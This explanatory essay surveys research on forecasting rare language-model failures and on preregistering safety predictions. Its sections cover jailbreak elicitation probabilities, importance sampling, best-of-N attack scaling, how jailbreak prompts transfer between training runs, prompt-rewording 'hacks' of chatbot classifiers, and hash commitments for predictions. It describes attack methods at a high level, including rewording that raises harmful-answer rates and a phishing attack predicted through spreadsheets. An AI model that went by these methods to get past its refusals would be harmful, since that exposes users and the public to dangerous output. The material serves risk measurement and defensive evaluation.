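A developer tests a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, and users then send it billions. A failure that occurs once in a million requests will probably not appear in testing but will almost certainly occur after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, presents a way to estimate the risk of such failures from tests in which none occurred.

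Their method relies on the randomness of a chatbot's replies. The same request can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. They define a request's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour. This measures how close each request came to working, which a tester can't recover from a record that says only "refused". The forecast then takes five steps.

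1. Collect a sample of requests of the kind in question and measure p for each.
2. Define Q(n) as the value of p that only one request in n reaches: P(p ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n. A sample of 1,000 requests gives a fair idea of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but it contains nothing as extreme as Q(100,000).
3. Convert each p to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(1/n) = a·s(n) + b, where s(n) is the score that one request in n reaches and a is negative. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect a line of this kind for many distributions.
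5. Extend the line to the larger n, which gives s(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert back: Q(n) = exp(−exp(−s(n))). (Jones and colleagues print the first of these formulas with a minus sign before b, but the plus follows from their own preceding line.)

The line describes a power law, in which −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the best request in 100 has a one in 100 million chance of working (10⁻⁸) and the best in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved, and if it keeps halving, the best request in 10,000 will work 1% of the time (10⁻²) and the best in 100,000 will work 10% of the time (10⁻¹). A developer whose tests produced only refusals could then predict that some user will find a request that works 10% of the time.

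Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Anthropic's Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 such requests. The researchers measured the elicitation probabilities of up to 1,000 requests, forecast the highest among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and checked the forecast against the measured value. They mostly measured elicitation probability as the probability of one fixed harmful reply, because they could compute it from the model's word probabilities without sampling thousands of answers.

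The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 50, but the probabilities were tiny and spread over many orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 250. The forecasts came within a factor of ten 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. They underestimated the risk, the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model, in 34% of cases, against 72% for the simpler method.

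Two related quantities were easier to forecast. One was the share of requests whose elicitation probability passes a set threshold, which the method typically got right within a factor of six or seven. The simpler method was wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more. The other was the chance that at least one of n requests succeeds when each user tries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

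The chance that at least one request works can be high even if no single request works often, because small chances add up over many users. With 1,000 measured requests, the forecast of this chance was off by a factor of about 20 on average.

In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled real replies and counted those that contained a key piece of the instructions, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best request would work more than half of the time. They also forecast which of two automated attackers, a cheap one that could make many attempts or an expensive one that could make few, would find the more effective request. These forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always naming the more frequent winner. Their accuracy was 79% when the attackers' results differed by more than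 a factor of 100.

For a register, the main limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew their test requests from the same source as the later ones. They did not study what happens when users start asking for different things or when attackers adapt to the model's defences. They also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while a popular chatbot receives millions of times more requests than its testers send. Finally, someone has to choose a harm before measuring anything. The method can estimate how often that harm will occur even if it never appeared in testing, but it doesn't identify other harms to test for.

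### Measuring rare failures with less testing

Measuring small probabilities is the slowest step, since it takes tens of thousands of replies to accurately estimate the rate of a failure that happens once in 10,000. Several studies from 2026 present methods that take less work, so more developers, and in some cases outsiders, could base a prediction on a measurement.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 openly harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave its single most likely answer, both complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, Llama had complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests and Qwen with 63.9%. Whether a prediction that one model is safer than another proves correct can therefore depend on how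 many replies the tester samples.

Their shortcut is importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves often, sample from this unsafe version, and then give each harmful reply a smaller weight to reflect how unlikely the real model was to write it:

estimated risk = average over samples of [P(reply from real model) / P(reply from unsafe version)] × [1 if harmful, 0 if not]

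Suppose 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The real model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then (250 / 5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. If the tester drew 500 replies from the real model instead, there would be about a 95% chance that none were harmful. On benchmarks, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

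Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, the risk for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Predicting the risk of one exact sentence is therefore little help in predicting the risk when the next user asks the same thing in other words.

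Angell and colleagues had more success with whole collections of requests. From 30% of the reworded requests, they predicted the chance that at least one of the others would exceed a given risk, and the predictions followed the measured values closely. If F(t) is the share of measured requests with a risk of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. The test was fairly easy, though. They describe splitting all the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" requests would have been rewordings of requests they had already measured. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

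An attacker who fails can also try again, and Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast what persistence will achieve. The earlier sum for ten tries, 1 − 0.95¹⁰, assumes that every request has the same chance of success. In practice some requests give way easily and others almost never do. Feng and colleagues model the spread of these chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and derive a rule for extrapolating from n attempts per request to a larger number N:

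success after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

The constant α comes from fitting the curve to the small test. If α is 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share of requests on which the attack fails. An attack that succeeds on 80% of requests after 100 attempts would succeed on about 90% after 1,000.

They tested the rule on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attacks, two models and two judging programs. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A method that assumed each request's observed success rate was its true rate was off by 12.04 points, mainly because it assumed that if 100 attempts at a request had failed, all later attempts would fail too. They also reversed the calculation, and in one case predicted that an attacker would need 466 attempts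 per request to succeed on 95% of them, when the true figure was 484. In two other cases they predicted 382 attempts when the true figure was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters did worse on the first attempt than one that uses a specially trained model, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A prediction that one attack will beat another could be right or wrong depending on the number of attempts, so that number belongs in the prediction's field for conditions and effort. The fitted constants apply only to the set of requests used to fit them.

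Outsiders who can only send messages to a commercial model have fewer options. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built a method for them in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* and tested it on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It generates random prompts by a fixed rule based on a second language model, keeps those that produce the most extreme behaviour, searches near them for worse ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, and 30 of 100 prompts cross the threshold after two rounds, the estimated chance that a random prompt crosses it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The method needed as few as 200 queries.

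The failures they measured were fairly mild. Models gave replies that ran on far too long, and the open models also repeated themselves. The estimates changed substantially when they changed which model generated the prompts. They present the results as controlled reference measures and warn readers not to treat them as rates in real use. This may be an advantage for a registered prediction, because the engineer could predict a model's score on a public, repeatable measure like this, and a critic could check it without her company's help.

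### Would an identical model fail on the same prompts?

Every method so far starts from a finished model. A developer that wants to predict vulnerabilities earlier has to reason from the training data, the safety training and the faults of similar models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how far such reasoning could go by checking whether two identically trained models fail on the same prompts.

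A language model first learns from a very large body of text, in pretraining, and then learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, in post-training. Both stages involve random choices, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the texts, which the developer sets with a number called a seed. Chang and colleagues took 25 different collections of pretraining text, which they call data recipes. For each recipe they used three models that differed only in their pretraining seed, and gave each the same safety training twice, with different post-training seeds. This produced 150 small models with one billion parameters each.

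They ran 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every model and recorded how often the model failed to refuse each one. They then calculated the correlation between two models' results across the prompts, correcting for the noise of sampling only 20 replies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models have the same weak spots.

"Twins", two models from one pretraining run with different post-training seeds, correlated at 0.984 in which prompts worked on them. Models from different pretraining runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, and models built from different data at 0.779. Random variation between pretraining runs therefore mattered much more than the choice of data. Repeating a run from its own seed did not fully reproduce the weak spots. When Chang and colleagues did this twice for one model, on different hardware, the results correlated at only 0.844.

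They fixed their predictions and the rules for interpreting them before each experiment, and they published the predictions with the outcomes. The table shows the predictions most relevant to foreseeing vulnerabilities.

| Prediction | Result | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| In most recipes, twins match best, then models from the same data, then models from different data | 25 of 25 recipes | Yes |
| Changing the data affects which prompts work at least as much as changing the pretraining run | Correlation falls 0.032 for the data, 0.173 for the run | No, the reverse |
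| How often models fail varies more between recipes than between pretraining runs | 51% of the variation against 31% | Yes, but the range for the 51% is 13% to 72% |
| The difference between twins and other same-data pairs shrinks as models grow | 0.204, 0.211 and 0.171 at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters | No |
| That difference remains when people label the replies | 0.156 | Yes |
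| Two runs that share only their starting parameters, or only the order of the texts, match better than runs that share neither | 0.822 in both cases, against 0.823 | No, and Chang and colleagues had dropped part of this prediction before the result |
| Repeating a run from its own seed gives a match between those of twins and same-data pairs, nearer the latter | 0.844 | Yes |
| Fewer prompts reliably break every model in a group as the group widens from one run to one recipe to all recipes | 16.2%, 6.8%, 0.5% | Yes |
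| The best attack template differs between two runs on the same data in at least a third of pairs | 73% | Yes |
| A model's weak spots identify its pretraining run among 75 at least 95% of the time | 75 of 75 | Yes |
| The same weak spots identify the data recipe of an unfamiliar run less than half of the time | 48% | Narrowly |
| If one judges two recipes by one model each, the share of comparisons in the wrong order is "not negligible" | 23.4% | No threshold to judge by |
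| Two models from one pretraining run with different safety data match better than models from two runs with the same safety data | 0.558 against 0.811 | No |
| Measurements of a model before its safety training predict the weak spots peculiar to its run | 0.014, within a range that includes zero | No |

Chang and colleagues reported the first twelve of these in the main text, along with five others, three of which were technical checks. On a plain reading, three of the seventeen failed. The last two predictions come from a separate list that can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because it leaves out most of the checks that succeeded. The list of predictions appears as an appendix to the results, and no outside registry confirms its dates, but Chang and colleagues were unusually frank in it. They recorded eleven changes they made to rules or designs after registering them, and eleven analyses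 they chose after seeing data. For instance, they had predicted that close rivals among attack templates would swap places between runs at least twice as often as between twins. The registered calculation gave 3.1 times, but they then noticed that their way of grouping the templates inflated the figure. A different grouping gave 1.5 times.

The two failures at the bottom of the table matter most to a developer. Replacing the safety data changed a model's weak spots more than a new pretraining run did, so a developer that revises its safety training cannot assume that the old list of working prompts still applies. Chang and colleagues also did no better than chance when they tried to forecast a run's particular weak spots from the model as it was before safety training. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither people nor the most advanced models can effectively identify the hidden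 signals in a dataset that will give a model unintended biases or unsafe habits. It proposes an automated estimate for the dataset as a whole and leaves finding the responsible examples to later work. The engineer's suspicion is different because a person can notice a lack of spreadsheets in the training data.

Broader patterns carry over to a new pretraining run much better than individual prompts do. For each model, Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked most often. Those prompts worked 93% as often on a model from another run of the same data, and 92% as often on a model built from different data. Attack templates, which are reusable wrappers for any harmful request, kept roughly the same order of strength between runs, with a rank correlation of 0.74. A template that led another by more than 20 percentage points on one model lost that lead in another run 8.9% of the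 time, compared with 25.3% for leads of 10 to 20 points.

Part of the prompt set combined 91 templates with 300 harmful requests. Chang and colleagues estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both to isolate the effect of pairing a particular template with a particular request. After this subtraction, the difference in correlation between twins and other same-data pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Different runs therefore agree largely because some templates are strong and some requests are hard to refuse, while the particular combinations that work are mostly specific to a single run.

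The study's models are tiny beside commercial ones, and all come from one family with similar training. The program that judged the replies missed many refusals on jailbreak prompts, and an audit lowered its average failure rate from 53% to about 28%. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models themselves and found a smaller difference between twins and other pairs than the program had, 0.156 against 0.203, but still clearly above zero. Nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for a model the size of GPT-5.4.

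### Which predictions do current methods support?

Predictions of how often a known kind of failure will occur have the strongest support. A developer can make them with a finished model and a sample of requests that resembles what users will send. Feng and colleagues came within two percentage points for a fixed set of requests and a stated number of attempts. For very rare failures, a factor of ten is a more realistic margin. Real use is harder to predict because users change. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed past ChatGPT conversations through unreleased models. Their estimates were usually within two to five times the real rate, but one was off by a factor of 21. Replaying public conversations instead gave weaker results. A rate prediction should therefore state a range and name the source of its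 requests.

The direction of a change is predictable if the change is large. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes by testing one model from each, they got the order wrong in 23.4% of cases, and in 14.8% even when the recipes were at least two points apart. A developer that predicts "the new model will be easier to jailbreak" from a two-point gap therefore has a substantial chance of being wrong. It should state the size of the change it expects.

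The evidence is mixed on whether developers can predict a class of failure, such as one family of attack templates or one kind of file. The strength of a class carries over from one model to the next well enough for a developer to predict that an attack far stronger than others today will still be stronger on its next model. But outsiders can predict the same thing from published results, so the base rate is high and a correct prediction deserves little credit. Predicting a class that nobody has tried would deserve much more. The methods described here don't help with such predictions, because in each of them the researchers chose the harm before measuring it. The engineer's idea about spreadsheets came from knowing the training process, and no published test shows how often such ideas turn out to be right. Chan's doubt about whether developers differ in foresight remains unresolved for predictions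 of untried classes, where it matters most.

Predictions of exact inputs have the weakest support. A developer that already has the model can run the prompt, but the result is then a finding, not a prediction. A developer that doesn't have it yet must rely on similar models, which are poor guides. In the study by Chang and colleagues, a prompt that broke one model at least nine times in ten was equally reliable on its twin 75.0% of the time, and on a model built from different data 58.7% of the time. Someone with a twin to experiment on therefore has only a small advantage over someone with an unrelated model that had the same safety training. The likelihood ratio for a correct prediction is 75.0 / 58.7, or about 1.3, which would raise an outsider's 20% belief in the author's insight to 24%. The engineer's entry avoids this weakness because it lists 200 requests but depends only on how many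 of them succeed, not on which ones.

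## Where can a prediction be registered, and who keeps the date?

According to the engineer's entry, the developer has until 9 March, the day before testing starts, to register her prediction. If the developer keeps the file on its own server, a critic has only the company's word that nobody edited it on 20 March, after the first results came in. Registration removes that doubt because someone outside the company holds the text and its date.

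Scientists get the same protection from preregistration. Researchers upload their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis to a repository that timestamps them, and they link to the entry when they submit the study for publication, as Carro, Burnell and colleagues describe in *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for testing AI systems. Reviewers and readers can then compare the plan with what the researchers did. The researchers may still change their methods or explore the data in unplanned ways, but the record shows which results came from the plan.

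Preregistration exists mainly to prevent p-hacking, which means analysing the same data in many ways and reporting only the analysis that gives a statistically significant result. A developer misleads its readers in the same way if it makes forty private guesses about its model and publishes only the three that came true.

### Five places to lodge the same prediction

An outsider needs to know four things about the place where a developer registers a prediction: who sets the date, who can read the prediction, whether the developer can change or withdraw it, and who decides whether it came true. The table compares two research registries, the forecasting website Metaculus, a private auditor and a regulator.

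| Place | Who sets the date | Who can read the text | Changes and withdrawal | Who decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Framework (OSF) | The site | The authors and people they choose, until an embargo ends | Authors can update an entry, but the old version stays. Withdrawal leaves a public notice. | Nobody, unless the text names a judge |
| AsPredicted | The site | The authors and people they choose, until an author makes it public | Authors can't edit a finished entry, but they can file another | Nobody, unless the text names a judge |
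| Metaculus | The site | Everyone | Administrators can void a question that has become unclear | The site's administrators |
| Auditor | The auditor | Whoever the contract allows | Depends on the contract | The auditor or a laboratory it hires |
| Regulator | The regulator | Officials, and the public if the rules say so | Depends on the rules | The regulator or a laboratory it appoints |

The research registries are free and open to anyone, and OpenAI used OSF for the predictions it registered for GPT-5.4. Their main weakness is that an author can keep entries hidden. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, consider a researcher who privately registers many versions of a study and reveals the one that worked. They point out that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that OSF makes every entry public after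 its embargo. A developer could still file forty quite different predictions on AsPredicted and leave the thirty-seven misses private. OSF's safeguard is stronger, but a critic still has to find all the entries, and a company's staff could file them from several accounts. To make hidden entries detectable, a developer can number its predictions and state in each one how many it is registering for that release. If it then reveals only numbers 4, 11 and 32 of 40, readers can see that 37 are missing.

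On Metaculus, unlike the registries, other people put their own probabilities on the question, so the developer gets an outside estimate of the base rate made in the same weeks as its own prediction. But attackers can read the question too, so the engineer could not post her spreadsheet attack there until her company had fixed the fault. The site is better suited to predictions that would not help an attacker, such as whether a named laboratory will report a higher failure rate for the new model than for the old one.

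An auditor can hold a prediction that would be dangerous to publish, and can also test it. Carro and colleagues suggest that evaluators with sensitive plans share them with secure third parties or review boards. The public then has to trust the auditor, which is harder if the developer chose the auditor and pays its fees.

A regulator does not depend on the developer's fees and may have the power to punish a false filing. But developers may exaggerate dangers to avoid punishment, as Chan expected, and a company that fears lawsuits may word its filing too vaguely for anyone to use against it later.

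All five can show when the text arrived, but not what the author already knew. If the engineer had secretly run the spreadsheet test first, her entry would carry the same genuine timestamp. This problem also arises when scientists register a study they have already finished. Carro and colleagues argue that reviewer feedback helps, because a researcher who has already collected the data can't make even the minor changes to the plan that a reviewer might require. An auditor could apply this idea to the engineer's prediction by choosing 50 of the 200 requests after she lodges her entry.

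### What registers changed in medicine

Medicine has the longest experience with registers. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared heart-disease trials from before and after registration became normal. They searched for every randomised trial of a drug or dietary supplement that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012 with direct costs above $500,000 a year. They left out smaller trials because researchers are more likely to leave those unpublished if they fail.

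Of the 55 trials found, none of the 30 published before 2000 had been registered before publication. All 25 published from 2000 onwards had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US government register where researchers declare the primary outcome, the main result used to judge the treatment.

Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones (8%). One trial in each group found significant harm, and the rest found no clear effect.

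The later trials also show how registration could have caused the drop. Twelve of the 25 reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had not declared a primary outcome in advance, they could have presented that measure as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that the share of positive trials might then have been similar to the share before 2000.

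They also tested other explanations. Benefits would have been harder to find if later trials had compared new drugs with effective older ones instead of placebos, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Companies had sponsored or supplied medicines for 23 of the 25 later trials, but company influence would normally make trials more likely to report benefits. A before-and-after comparison still can't rule out other changes around 2000 as causes. For example, approvals of new cardiovascular drugs had been falling since about 1998, so later researchers may have had fewer good treatments to test.

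The study has another weakness that matters for AI predictions. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its researchers had registered it before publishing. But their list shows that 18 of the 25 registered trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public, so most of the researchers must have registered after work had begun. This may have done little harm, since many trials hide their results from the researchers until the end. But nothing hides test results from an AI developer, so it could register a prediction the day before publication, after it had seen the results.

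Registration also does not make researchers report what they registered. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began or, failing that, a register entry. If researchers had amended the entry, the team recovered the pre-trial version from the register's archive. They then compared every declared outcome with every outcome in the published article.

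All five journals endorsed CONSORT, reporting guidelines that allow researchers to change outcomes if they say so and explain why. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted an openly declared change as correct reporting. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies. The trial researchers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes they had declared, but only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial on average, without saying they were new. A review of 27 earlier studies had also found discrepancies in primary outcomes, in a median of 31% of trials.

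The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one, while *The Lancet* published 80% of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days. Some editors defended the switching. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that it was acceptable if it did not affect a trial's main results.

The registers had worked as records, since the team could find 756 discrepancies and later learned of only two that it had coded wrongly. But nobody had been using them. Checking one trial took between one and seven hours, and the journals had not done it before publication. The engineer's entry of fewer than 250 words would take minutes to check, but an AI developer still needs to settle in advance who will compare the prediction with the outcome and where they will publish the answer, because it publishes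 its own system card without a journal editor.

Goldacre and colleagues followed the rule they were enforcing. They added two measures that were not in their original protocol, and they reported and explained both additions in their article.

### Predicting a model that nobody has released

Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet, and a released chatbot can produce new data at any time. Thomas and colleagues faced this problem with researchers who use chatbots to classify documents. Such a researcher can reword the instructions until the chatbot gives the desired answer, then register the winning version as if it were a plan. Their solution is to register a test of a model that is not yet available:

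1. Develop the whole procedure on current models.
2. Register it, together with a rule that says which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the procedure on that model and report the result.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020. People had presumably written all of them, because chatbots were not yet widely available. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. They tried 11 configurations, which differed in the wording of the instructions, the examples given, the randomness of the replies and the number of items per message. They called a configuration a "hack" if it led a model to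 label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the second day at least 53% of the time.

They registered the procedure on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026. The eligible models were general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that appeared after that date on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They excluded variants labelled mini, lite, nano or small, and special-purpose models, such as those for coding or images. If several eligible models came out together, the one OpenRouter listed first would count. If more than half of a model's answers were unusable, they would discard the model.

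The first eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20, released on 31 March, six days later. As a follow-up, they tested five later releases: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last of these came out on 27 May. They also compared each model with its successor across all 20 models in the study, including 14 released before the registration.

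| Comparison | Hacks on the earlier model | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |
| Registered test, GPT 5.4 to Grok 4.20, both tasks | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |

The registered test started from GPT 5.4, which was missing from the registration's list of earlier models because it had come out shortly before. Thomas and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. Starting from GPT 5.4 did not help their case. According to their published figures, starting from GPT 5.3 Chat, the next most recent model, would have given them five hacks, all of which failed on Grok 4.20.

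The food-diary figure of 72.7% is weaker than it looks. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time, so a "hack" produced by luck would disappear on a second try about 69% of the time, even if the model had not changed. Thomas and colleagues say that a result would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and that they chose the lower threshold of 53% to detect small shifts. Only two food-diary results in the study reached 59%.

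The results on Grok 4.20 are better evidence for the method. Five of the 22 combinations of task and configuration crossed the threshold on that model, and four of these had not worked on GPT 5.4. A researcher who could try every combination on Grok 4.20 would have found a hack easily, while one who had committed to a configuration beforehand would probably have chosen one that failed. Registration protected the result by ending the search, even though the new model was still easy to manipulate.

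A developer can use the same design to predict vulnerabilities. The engineer's entry names the snapshot of 1 March, but she could write a second entry about the first general-purpose chatbot that her company sells after 1 June, excluding any version labelled small or specialised. The entry would be void if no such model appeared by the end of the year. Thomas and colleagues advise writing the rule so precisely that a stranger could decide whether any new release qualifies. They found this difficult because companies keep adding and retiring families of models. The registration should also say when a model may be discarded, or the developer could drop one after seeing an unwelcome result.

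Their protection is weaker for a developer, however, because its staff can use its next model before release. Thomas and colleagues could not have tested Grok 4.20 on 25 March because the public had no access to it. Staff at xAI almost certainly did, since the release was six days away. A developer can register predictions before training begins, which gives strong evidence of foresight but leaves its staff little information to base them on. It can also predict how a competitor's next model, to which it has no early access, will behave. A correct prediction there would show that its staff understand a type of failure, though it would be weaker evidence of their knowledge of their own product.

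The wait for a competitor's next model is short. A researcher who registered a prediction on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model from any of the four companies. Waiting for the same company's next release would usually take longer.

The prediction should concern a class of attack rather than a particular prompt. Most of the hacks did not work on the next model, which fits what Chang and colleagues found for individual jailbreak prompts.

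### Has AI testing adopted preregistration?

*PREP-Eval* is the most detailed attempt to bring preregistration into AI testing. It divides an evaluation into six phases: setting goals, designing the tests, planning the project, collecting data, analysing them, and drawing conclusions. At the end of the project-planning phase, the evaluators file the plan in a time-stamped repository, privately or publicly. At the end of the last phase, they add a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Carro and colleagues consider departures completely acceptable if the evaluators can explain them clearly.

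Such a registration commits the evaluators to a method and may list the outcomes they expect, but unlike the engineer's entry, it doesn't have to include a prediction that could fail. It would still help the engineer, because a record of the tests the company planned makes it harder to hide the ones that went badly.

The protocol has little practical record so far. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with six cases, including red-teaming GPT-3 to find prompts that often produce false statements, but none is a real preregistration. They reconstructed five from other people's completed studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. They say the protocol does not suit very short deadlines or purely exploratory work, which describes much red-teaming before a release. The protocol also has no registry, and they write that someone will need to maintain a repository of preregistrations but do not say who.

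Carro and colleagues cite 2025 guidance that calls preregistration a gold standard for designing evaluations, and a 2024 statement by Britain's AI Security Institute that it uses preregistration to work faster while maintaining quality. They add that these recommendations give few details on how to preregister.

A count of how many evaluations have a public preregistration would show whether anyone follows this advice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a count. It presents a public database of AI test results collected from leaderboards, papers and developers, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Each benchmark's record has a field for a link to a preregistration, and that field is empty for all 635.

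The 0.0% figure shows only that the database holds no links to preregistrations, and some of the benchmarks' authors may have registered their plans elsewhere. Software fills most of the database by extracting information from existing sources, but the preregistration link appears to be one of the database's own fields, which stay empty unless somebody fills them in. The only other field at 0.0%, which records whether a benchmark is still maintained, depends on developers volunteering the information.

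Other counts in the database are better evidence of how little developers write down. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of replies. For the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside party, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers 0.0%. A prediction has to state these same settings, and developers that don't record them for completed tests are unlikely to record them in advance.

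Reuel and colleagues also reviewed 52 papers on how to conduct and report AI evaluations. In the framework they developed from that review, they ask evaluators to preregister a reporting plan and, if the plan must stay secret, to consider publishing a hash of it.

### What the law makes developers file

Developers of the most powerful models already have to give governments or the public some documents around the time of release. These documents are dated, but they mostly contain findings and descriptions of procedures rather than predictions.

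California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They must publish a general safety framework too and, within 30 days of any material change to it, the new version with their reasons. Developers post the reports on their own websites, so an outsider needs an independent copy to be sure of the date.

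SB 53 covers foreseeable risks, but only very large ones, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. Flattery and ordinary phishing emails fall far below that threshold. The law does not require developers to say which vulnerabilities they expect outsiders to find after release.

Companies sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Carro and colleagues note that it commits signatories to state-of-the-art evaluations of their models' systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Before putting a model with such risks on the market, its developer prepares a report for the Commission's AI Office on the model, the tests, the remaining risks and the reasons for release. The AI Office is an independent keeper of the date, unlike a company's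 website, but the public does not see the full report.

The Code does require one prediction that can be checked. Signatories divide each systemic risk into tiers, and in their safety frameworks they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must justify the estimate, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the AI Office can later compare it with what happened. But the estimate concerns how capable and dangerous future models will be, and a developer could forecast that accurately without foreseeing any way its safeguards would fail. A signatory could attach an entry like the engineer's to its report, which would give the AI Office a dated prediction of a vulnerability, but the Code does not require this.

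## How can a developer commit to a prediction without publishing it?

The engineer's entry describes a way to get phishing emails out of a public chatbot. If her company posts the entry on 9 March and she is right, criminals can copy the method a month before the laboratory finishes its test. A private entry on a research registry such as OSF would keep the text from the public for a while, but the embargo could end before the company has fixed the fault, and a break-in at the registry would expose the text at once. If the company keeps the file to itself, outsiders can't be sure when it was written.

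The developer can use a hash commitment, publishing a hash of the prediction now and the text itself later. Anyone can then check that the two match, and nobody outside the company has to hold the text in the meantime.

Anthropic faced the same conflict when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and that maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found. Describing the unfixed flaws would have helped attackers, but leaving them out made the claims hard to verify. Carlini and colleagues therefore published hashes of fifteen documents, each a report of a flaw or a program that exploits one, and promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting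 the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

### From text to hash and back

A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a file of any length into a string of a set length. SHA-3-512, for example, returns 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one character of the file gives a completely different string. The documentation of falsify, a free program that hashes test plans, gives an example in which lowering a plan's pass mark from 0.85 to 0.80 changes the start of its hash from 9cb2a71b to 77559d46.

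The engineer can commit to her prediction in six steps:

1. Fix the exact text. She saves the final wording as a file, with her company's name in it, and stops editing. An extra space or a different kind of line break would change the hash, so she keeps this exact file and doesn't rely on retyping it later.
2. Add a salt, which is a long string of random characters. Her computer generates 64 of them, and she pastes them in as the last line.
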